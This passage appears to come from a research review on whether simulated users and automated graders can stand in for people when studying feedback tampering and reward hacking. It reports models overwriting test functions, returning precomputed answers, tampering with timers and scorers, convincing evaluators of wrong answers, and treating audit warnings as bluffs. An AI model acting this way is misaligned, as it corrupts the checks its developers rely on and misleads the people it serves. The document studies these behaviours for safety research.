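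In τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, an agent handles customers' requests to change flights or return goods, and a language model normally plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers across 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in both cases. The people, recruited online in the United States, followed a written role, such as a traveller who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and filled in a survey afterwards. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

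The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, and with some of them its success rate reached 77.8%. Differences in the transcripts may explain the gap. One participant who wanted to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode, and needed eight turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same customer in polished sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When the agent opened the wrong reservation, a participant just repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested what to do next.

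To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues introduced the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six components describe behaviour: communication style ($D_1$), how the customer gives out information ($D_2$), how they express uncertainty and ask questions ($D_3$), and how they react to errors ($D_4$). Each component averages several measurements. If a measurement is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

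$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100.$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. The full index is

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big).$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, after sorting the tasks by difficulty. For Eval, a language model reads a conversation and answers the same survey as the person who took part. The Eval score is 100 minus the average difference between their answers, as a percentage of the scale. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while comparing groups of people with each other gave 92.7.

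| Component | Between groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Giving out information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style, which includes how often the customer types a dash, accounts for about two fifths of the difference between 92.7 and 76.0. For an experiment on feedback corruption, the ratings matter much more than style. Of the 16 simulators in the paper's main results, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, with an Eval of 78.3, but it had the third-lowest index, so an experimenter who chose a simulated rater by its index would have passed over it.

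### Inflated ratings and automatic rewards

Zhou and colleagues examined the ratings given by GPT-5.1, a typical model. Compared with the people who had held the conversations, it overrated the agent's general performance by 18% of the scale and its human-likeness by 55%. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

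The benchmark's automatic reward, which checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state, also differed from people's judgments. Of the conversations it marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% to be successful. Of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% to be failed or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward leaves out much of what users care about, including whether the agent was right to refuse a request that broke the company's policy.

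Some of the 70.6% could also come from mistakes by participants, who judged success mainly from the conversation. A customer who is told that a return has gone through may not notice that the agent returned the wrong item. The automatic reward is right in that case, much as it was for the diner with the false booking confirmation. Because τ-bench has known faults in its tasks and rewards, the figures do not show how often this happened.

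The researchers also tried to correct a simulator by changing its instructions. For 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on these tasks. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7%, while people did so in 6%. It also showed less emotion than before. Its User-Sim Index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, testing one prompt on 50 tasks does not prove that prompting cannot work. Still, a simulated user told to be difficult may not be difficult in the way people are.

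### Which people a simulator resembles

A simulator may also resemble some users more than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers' calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the respective success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

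The calibration errors are probably somewhat too high. Seshadri and colleagues classed tasks as hardest if the agent failed them in all five runs with simulated customers. The agent succeeded on these tasks 30.8% of the time with Americans. If the agent's real success rate with simulated customers on a task were 20%, it would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so fresh simulated runs would probably have narrowed the gap. This does not explain the difference between dialects, since all groups had the same tasks and the same simulated baseline.

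The choice of language model to simulate the user affects the agent's success rate about as much as a human user's dialect does. On the full set of retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

This variation matters for targeted tampering because the small-minority defence, described in the previous section, depends on the most easily influenced few per cent of users and on how harshly everyone else punishes mistakes. A simulator could match people's average rating without containing anyone like the most trusting 2%. It could also contain too many such users, since Williams and colleagues wrote their gameable users into the simulation rather than sampling them from a real population.

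### Assistants trained with different simulators

A poor simulator does more damage when an assistant learns from it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to role-play a person, and another was the same model after further training on human messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post or personal statement, with two assistants side by side and pick the better reply at each turn.

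People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the assistant trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

The assistant trained with the role-player had nevertheless seemed to improve greatly in test conversations with the role-player, where automated judges scored it 88.5 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for the original assistant. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scored only 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the original. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger language model for the role-player did not significantly improve the assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator produced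 better assistants.

Williams and colleagues also used role-playing models, so some of what their assistants learned may work only on such models. But they took the ratings from the simulated user itself, while in Suh and colleagues' experiment the simulated user wrote messages and separate judges scored the conversation. Dishonest tricks may also carry over to people more easily than good writing does. A false booking confirmation depends only on the user being unable to see the error, not on a fine understanding of how people write.

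### Simulated preference labels

Simulated raters can also supply preference data. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated raters' labels with human ones. GPT-4, given a single prompt, agreed with human annotators on 65% of pairs. The annotators agreed with each other on 66%, so by this measure the model was almost as good a substitute for a human annotator as another person.

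Training with the single-prompt rater, however, gave qualitatively different results from training with human raters, especially for over-optimisation. In over-optimisation, a model's reward-model score keeps rising while its replies get worse by the standard the reward model is supposed to represent. Dubois and colleagues concluded that their simulated raters were too consistent, so they replaced the single rater with a pool of 13, made from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. The simulation then reproduced over-optimisation.

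The random flips make individual labels less accurate. If a rater agrees with people on 65% of pairs, flipping a quarter of its labels lowers the expected agreement to

$$0.75 \times 0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 = 57.5\%.$$

A simulator can agree with human raters less often than another does and still be a better model of what happens when a developer trains on the raters' labels. A likely reason is that inconsistent labels leave more mistakes in the reward model, which the policy learns to exploit.

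AlpacaFarm also did well at comparing training methods. The researchers' ranking of methods in simulation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking after training and evaluation with human feedback, or 0.94 without the models they had not trained themselves. This is good support for a comparative claim, although it concerns the quality of replies from language models of 2023. The added noise is also unsuitable for studying tampering, because the policy cannot influence random flips and the secure feedback assumption therefore still holds. The simulation reproduces a form of gaming, but its rankings may not hold for methods meant to prevent tampering.

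### Models that convince people of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the experiment with human raters that comes closest to tampering. It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more often right or merely more convincing, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

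Training used automated rewards instead of human ratings. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own. This programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's.

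The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These evaluators judged answers the model gave before and after training to 250 questions in each task, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
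|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the proportion of correct answers barely changed. For the last column, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, kept their arguments consistent, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

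The model was never trained on the evaluators' judgements. It had gamed a stand-in reward, and its effect on people was a by-product. If a developer had then trained it on these judgements, its influence on the evaluators would have counted as tampering. The result matters for work with simulated raters because tricks learned against an automated stand-in also worked on people.

A later replication, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on how ordinary the training was. It found that the code for the reading task cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), to 482 tokens before giving them to the model in training. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Since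 neither model could reliably identify the right answer, training could reward little except how plausible an answer sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, but gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, as in the original set-up, accuracy remained close to chance. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their rerun of the original set-up, so the original pattern seems to have depended on other details as well.

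They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, nor did they rerun the other reading version or the programming task with corrections. In the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because people with little time cannot check everything either. This describes a hurried rater reasonably well, but it is a less convincing reason to hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

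The finding that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but the replication undermines the claim that standard training, done properly, would produce such models. The experiments still show that training can produce them when the model has little or no chance of earning a high rating by doing the task. Wen and colleagues' model could seldom earn one by knowing the answer, and the assistant in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues could never earn one by making a booking, because its tool always failed. When Chandna and colleagues made correct answers possible and gave the reward model the means to check them, training improved accuracy.

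### Resisting pressure and noticing falsehoods

Most comparisons of simulated and human users involve people playing a role, and someone told to buy a flight has no reason to walk away. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this problem by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these customers, 793 went on to pay. At several points in a conversation, Chen had a simulator write the customer's next message based on everything said so far. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

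The simulator's messages scored an average of 0.09 too high for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 too high for those who did not. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient cut its average error by four-fifths, but the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly shrank because the simulated buyers were now too reluctant.

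Of these comparisons, this one comes closest to measuring susceptibility to influence, and it suggests that simulated users resist too little. However, it involved sales pressure rather than deception, and Chen measured interest in a purchase rather than ratings of the agent. The simulated customers decided to buy no more often than the real ones, but they kept talking where real people would have said they were busy.

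*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users planning trips, meals, gifts or lessons. It found significant differences in how positive their feedback was and in how aware they were of the assistant's false statements. Some of the difference may come from the study's method, because participants reported their own awareness while outside annotators judged that of the simulated users, and the people talked to a wider range of assistants. The assistant's errors were also accidental, which makes them easier to notice than falsehoods that training has selected because users miss them.

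### Which way the bias runs

Whether a simulation overstates or understates tampering depends on how its raters differ from people. Suppose a booking has failed. An honest report earns a rating of $h$. A false confirmation earns $d$ if the user does not notice the lie before rating, and $c$ if they do. If users notice with probability $q$, lying earns a higher average rating when

$$(1-q)\,d + q\,c > h, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{d-h}{d-c}.$$

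With ratings of $h = 3$, $d = 9$ and $c = 1$, lying gets a higher average rating than honesty if fewer than 75% of users notice the lie. If a simulated user is more forgiving of honest failure and gives it a 7, lying gets a higher average only if fewer than 25% notice. A simulation with such a user would understate tampering, because the assistant already receives nearly the highest rating for telling the truth.

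General leniency instead shrinks the differences between ratings. If the simulated user moves every rating halfway towards 10, honesty gets 6.5, an unnoticed lie 9.5 and a caught lie 5.5. The gain from an unnoticed lie falls from 6 points to 3, but the threshold is still 75% because the loss from being caught also halves. The effect on training depends on how the developer turns ratings into labels. If every rating of 6 or more counts as a thumbs-up, honesty already earns one and lying can only lose it. If the developer ranks conversations and keeps the best and worst, as Williams and colleagues did, halving all the differences leaves the order unchanged. Their method therefore removes much of the protection that a lenient rater might otherwise provide.

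A simulated rater who never notices a lie biases the result the other way. With $q = 0$, lying raises the assistant's average rating whenever $d$ is greater than $h$, however low users would rate a lie they discovered. Many real diners would also rate the reply before finding out, but some would look for a confirmation email first. If 30% did so and honest reports earned a 7, lying would lower the average rating, but a simulation with $q = 0$ would wrongly show an increase.

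A simulated user usually doesn't remember earlier conversations, whereas a person who has arrived at a restaurant to find no reservation will probably ask for a booking number next time. This raises $q$ for later lies, so a trick that keeps working in simulation might stop working on real customers. Even so, an angry customer's later bad ratings won't count against the original lie if the developer applies each rating only to the conversation in which the user gave it.

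Simulated raters may also be harder to manipulate than people in some ways. A language model can read a long argument in full and compare it with a source in seconds, while many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators ran out of time. People can also become attached to an assistant over months, which a two-turn simulation cannot reproduce. These differences would make a simulation understate tampering, and they are compatible with the weak resistance that Chen found. The evidence so far does not show whether simulations overstate or understate tampering overall.

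A simulator can score high for fidelity in ordinary conversation and still reward manipulation differently from people. Suppose people give an honest report a 6 and a false confirmation a 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. One simulator gives them a 7 and an 8, and another gives them a 7 and a 6. Each is off by one point on both replies, so each has an Eval of about 89, better than any simulator in Zhou and colleagues' main results. Training with the first would teach an assistant to lie, as training with people would, but training with the second would teach it to be honest. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to measure how much higher people and simulators each rate a manipulative reply than an honest one, which none of these comparisons did.

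## Automated graders in experiments and in use

Software now supplies much of the feedback in language-model training. To train a coding model, a developer gives it a programming problem, runs its answer against a set of tests, and rewards the model if the answer passes. A researcher studying this kind of training can use a real grader, the same tests a developer would use, whereas a simulated user only imitates a person.

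The true feedback is also easier to recover. It is the result the developer's tests would have given if the model had not tampered with them, and a researcher who suspects interference can rerun the saved code with a clean copy of the tests. A researcher could not repeat a diner's judgment in this way. The feedback channel in an experiment can therefore have nearly perfect structural validity. It is less certain that real test suites contain the loophole under study, or that another model would exploit it.

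### A test suite that the model can overwrite

In the environment built for *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, works on medium and hard problems from the coding-practice site LeetCode. The model is told that a function named run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but it isn't shown the function or told that defining one with the same name in its answer would replace the real one. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own version of the tests but fails the real ones. This is tampering because the model has replaced the function that evaluates its answer.

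Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole in every run without safeguards, usually within 80 to 100 training steps. Afterwards it hacked in about 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests. Copies trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of their answers. The researchers varied the function's name during evaluation, so the model had not just memorised one string.

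The training algorithm helps to explain how such a rare behaviour could spread. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times (16 in this case) and compares the answers with one another. It reinforces an answer with reward $q$ roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{q-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If eight of the 16 answers pass, each passing answer gets a weight of 1. If only one passes, it gets a weight of about 3.9. On a problem that the model cannot solve, an answer that replaces the tests is likely to be the only one that passes. At the rate measured before training, a batch of 256 answers would contain an attempted hack about once every four steps, which was evidently enough.

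The researchers argue that their loophole resembles mistakes people really make. If a developer defines the tests in set-up code that runs before the model's code, the model can overwrite them, and realistic coding tasks often name the functions or files that check the work. Nobody told the model to hack, and it could always earn the full reward by solving the problem. This supports a stronger existence claim than the booking experiment of Williams and colleagues, where the model could never earn a high rating by being honest.

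The 79% figure is much less general. When the prompt also explained that the function checks the solution and raises an error if a test fails, the trained model hacked in only about 21% of its answers. The researchers ran this version once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) examined what else affects the timing. They recorded 325 training runs, most of them with the same loophole, and noted the step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. This step depended on the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner. Even with identical settings, the median from five runs differed from the median of five further runs by 24% on average. Putting the same problems in a better order nearly doubled the number of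 steps before hacking took over.

Deng and colleagues also built a statistical model of training and fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The statistical model predicted the median step at which hacking took over in a model with 4 billion parameters, with an error of about 11%. Few other results in this field come as close to the predictive validity that a claim about rates needs. But the prediction was for the same problems with the same loophole, and a developer could not make it without knowing which loopholes a test suite contains.

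### When models leave the loopholes alone

The non-profit research group EleutherAI had more trouble producing the behaviour. *Investigating reward hacking* describes the group's environment, which contains about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether the solution really works. Some exploits are trivial, such as inserting a certain string as a comment. A harder one requires the submitted code to alter the inputs from which the grader computes the expected answers. A model could in principle work out each exploit from hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

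EleutherAI trained mainly the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI measured hacking by the gap between the flawed grader's rewards and the secure grader's. Some of the measured hacking was spurious, because honest solutions with bugs also widened the gap when they passed an incomplete set of tests.

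The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%, so the two models differed much more in their inclination to hack than in their ability.

The absence of hacking in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs doesn't show that flawed graders do little harm, since its later results suggest that the absence had at least as much to do with Qwen as with the environment. Qwen's disposition can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller Qwen 3 model learned to overwrite its tests in every unprotected run of the LeetCode experiment. One trick worked on every problem in that experiment, whereas if EleutherAI's 26 exploit types were equally common,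 a trick for one of them would work on only about 4% of problems, and training would seldom reinforce it. That difference may explain why the model didn't learn to hack, but this is a guess, and the other mixes of exploits that EleutherAI tried didn't produce hacking either.

A null result of this kind applies to one model trained in one way on one set of problems. A developer who changes the model has to rerun the experiment, and cannot assume that a more capable model will hack more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found mixed evidence on this. One comparison found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models, and another found the same except among Anthropic's Claude models. A third found less hacking in more capable models.

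### Loopholes in working pipelines

Real training pipelines contain such opportunities. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often agents used them during the development of a training system for coding agents, before its developers added defences. Agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and read the project's version history, where they might find the correct fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. The feedback was also sometimes wrong without any tampering by the agent. The grader itself applied the reference solution at a rate of 2.5%, so the reward no longer depended on the agent's work.

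Developers can repair many of these faults. The *LEGO-RL* developers withheld the tests until grading and reversed any edits to them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes an environment with similar protections, where an automated review found tampering with the tests in about 3.7% of attempts. These attempts succeeded 47% of the time, about 13 percentage points below the overall rate. The protections may have made tampering useless, but agents may also have tampered mostly on problems they could not solve.

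A grader can also reward bad work when its tests are intact. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests for 49 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the bugs and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8% when both had seen part of the correct fix. Without it, the newer model's rate fell to 32.0%. These percentages depend on both the tests and the attacking model, so an auditor's report of one is incomplete unless it names the model.

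The cheating that a test suite permits also differs from what agents do when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan examined 873 solutions that a public training set had included because they passed their tests. In 19.4% of them, the program behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. AI reviewers judged about a third of these differences to be real errors, or 6.9% of all the solutions. In one case, the code recognised the random numbers used by the tests and looked up the answers in a table. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the tests ran as written. Still, the 6.9% rate was measured on real training data, and no study of simulated users has been able to supply such a figure. It comes from 12 software projects that Rajan did not choose at random, and no person checked the reviewers' verdicts.

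### Cheating by models under test

Outside evaluators test models that have already been through the developer's training. METR, which tests AI systems on long technical tasks, found many cases of cheating by OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which the model had to write a fast program, and the scoring software compared the program's output with a known correct answer. The model wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated, and that also interfered with the timer. In another task, it replaced the scoring software with a version that always gave a perfect score.

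The rate of cheating varied widely by task. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set called HCAST. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. METR suggests that letting the model see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench may have made the function easier to bypass and drawn the model's attention to that possibility. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software around the model differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, an experimenter who shows the model its grader may get far more tampering than a developer who hides it.

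Adding instructions to the prompt made little difference. On the task where o3 always cheated, METR tested several added sentences and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. It did so in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the rise to 95% may well be chance. People who did METR's tasks were paid for good scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated as the models did. People did, however, have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

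None of these evaluations trained the model, so the cheating is evidence of habits it had already acquired. METR thinks its tasks are probably closer to the environments in which developers train models for high scores than to those in which they train models to follow instructions. If so, the results are better evidence about the high-score environments than about how a model treats an ordinary user.

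By June 2026, a model's cheating could determine the result of its evaluation. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
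|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. They differ so much partly because the test suite has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. A few disputed successes among those five can change the estimate a lot. Anyone who uses an automated grader's scores to check a simulation of tampering faces the same uncertainty, because the scores have to be corrected for tampering first.

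A model can also investigate the grader itself, beyond seeking the answer to one task. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Models that reason about the test

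A test suite runs the same way regardless of how a model interprets it, but a capable model may act on its guess about what the tests are for. It might behave well because it suspects a trap, or cheat because it thinks the task is a puzzle with an intended trick. METR raises the second possibility because some of its tasks may look like games that reward unusual solutions. Either behaviour may disappear in a setting that the model interprets differently.

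*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* examines how earlier checkpoints of o3, saved during capability training, reason about reward. The researchers had noticed the model reasoning more and more about whether it was being evaluated. In almost every environment, it seemed to be working out what the grader would reward, rather than whether the scenario was real, as they had first supposed. It often correctly identified an alignment test, reasoned at length and took the misaligned action anyway.

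They therefore built a prompt that describes no situation the model could judge to be real or fake. It contains a direct instruction and, in a field about grading, a hint that an odd number will earn more reward. The gaming rate is how often the model follows the hint. A version from late in training consistently gamed more than an early version, and more than the o3 that OpenAI released. The model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so the presence of a conspicuous hint does not alone explain the effect.

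Warnings reduced the gaming but did not end it. The late version still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, and even when the prompt gave a probability of an audit high enough to make detection almost certain. When it was told that a person would read its reasoning after any violation, it sometimes concluded that the threat was a bluff.

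That last result complicates the design of such experiments. An experimenter who adds "a person will review this" to a prompt wants to learn how the model behaves under review. If the model doesn't believe the sentence, the experiment measures how it behaves under a threat it doubts. The researchers warn against assuming that a model believes the consequences stated in a prompt. The same doubt applies to a simulated user's background notes, which a capable assistant might read as a clue to the test's purpose rather than as facts about a person.

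The model's motives are also hard to infer from its behaviour. In the discussion of the post, one commenter argued that such blatant gaming suggests a model that pursues only immediate reward, since a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid behaviour that could expose it. One of the researchers replied that developers rarely retrain a model heavily over such minor cheating, so a model with a long-term aim would also lose little by cheating. Both kinds of model would give the same odd number here, but they might behave very differently when the stakes were higher.

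It is also unclear why the released o3 gamed less. Its safety training may have weakened the tendency, or may have taught the model to recognise this sort of test. The researcher believes recognition is at least part of the answer, because the model discusses it at length in its reasoning, but had not yet run an experiment to confirm this for the toy environment.

A model that recognises a test can also look less interested in reward than it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) counted cases in which a model recognised a prompt as a test of its preferences and then chose against the stated grader. These cases were rare in versions of o3 and much more common in the later GPT-5.5, though only in the variant that placed the material in the user's message. METR has a similar worry about its own results. It might become more concerned if future models showed much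 less misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

A model that recognises a constructed coding task as a graded exercise is right, as it would be in a developer's real training run. Recognition therefore weakens a claim about training on automated graders less than it weakens a claim about how a model treats real users, whose requests are not graded exercises. The exception is a model that can tell a loophole planted by researchers from one left by accident. Qwen3-4B, which answered without any written reasoning in the LeetCode experiment, probably could not, but a frontier model might.

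### Where a script differs from a person

A test script runs the code and compares the outputs, so a lie like the false booking confirmation cannot change its result. To do that, a model has to alter the files, the surrounding software or the output itself. Learning to overwrite run_tests() does not teach a model what to tell a hesitant customer. It may make the model more willing to mislead people, but only an experiment with people, or with a good simulation of them, could establish that.

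Unless random inputs or timing affect the result, a grading script scores the same code the same way every time, so a trick that works once keeps working and training rewards it consistently. Human judgments vary from person to person and from day to day, and some people notice a lie that others miss. How quickly Qwen3-4B learned to exploit its loophole is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an assistant would learn to exploit its users.

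Finally, a grading script carries nothing over from one run to the next. If a developer restores the original file, the script will grade the next run as it did before the tampering. It is therefore reasonable here to assume, as Everitt and colleagues do in their proof about decoupled feedback, that the agent can return to earlier states. This also helps the model, since the same trick will keep passing a flawed test until somebody repairs it.

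Like a script, a language model used as a grader keeps no memory from one answer to the next unless the developer gives it one, but text can mislead it, as it can a person. *Steering RL Training* also used a language model to flag hacks during training. This judge classified 67% of answers correctly in a check beforehand, but only about 50% of the answers that the model in training produced. In one run the answers became unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to show that training had selected for length because it misled the judge. If it had, the model would have been influencing a reader, which experiments with a test script cannot show.

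## What deployed systems show

Few companies have published results from training a chatbot on its own users' ratings. The most detailed account comes from Meta, which used a kind of feedback that most users never give.

### Meta's training on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. These reactions cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one on the last message to end a chat warmly.

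Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a training signal partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. Users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is weak support for the choice, because 10 points is a hundred times the average rate, and people who like the chatbot probably both give hearts and return.

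Because users left so few hearts, the researchers trained a language model to predict them. It takes up to ten turns of conversation and a reply, and estimates the probability that the user will leave a heart. They trained it on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% to include enough of them. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the predictor scores the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It is in effect a simulated rater fitted to real ratings, unlike the prompted raters of Williams and colleagues. It scored some justified refusals too low because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

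The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Two other reward models, fitted to the preferences of expert annotators, scored helpfulness and safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
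| Hearts in live test, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because scores from this kind of reward model have no natural zero. Under the preference formula given at the start, a gap of 0.25 points means the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

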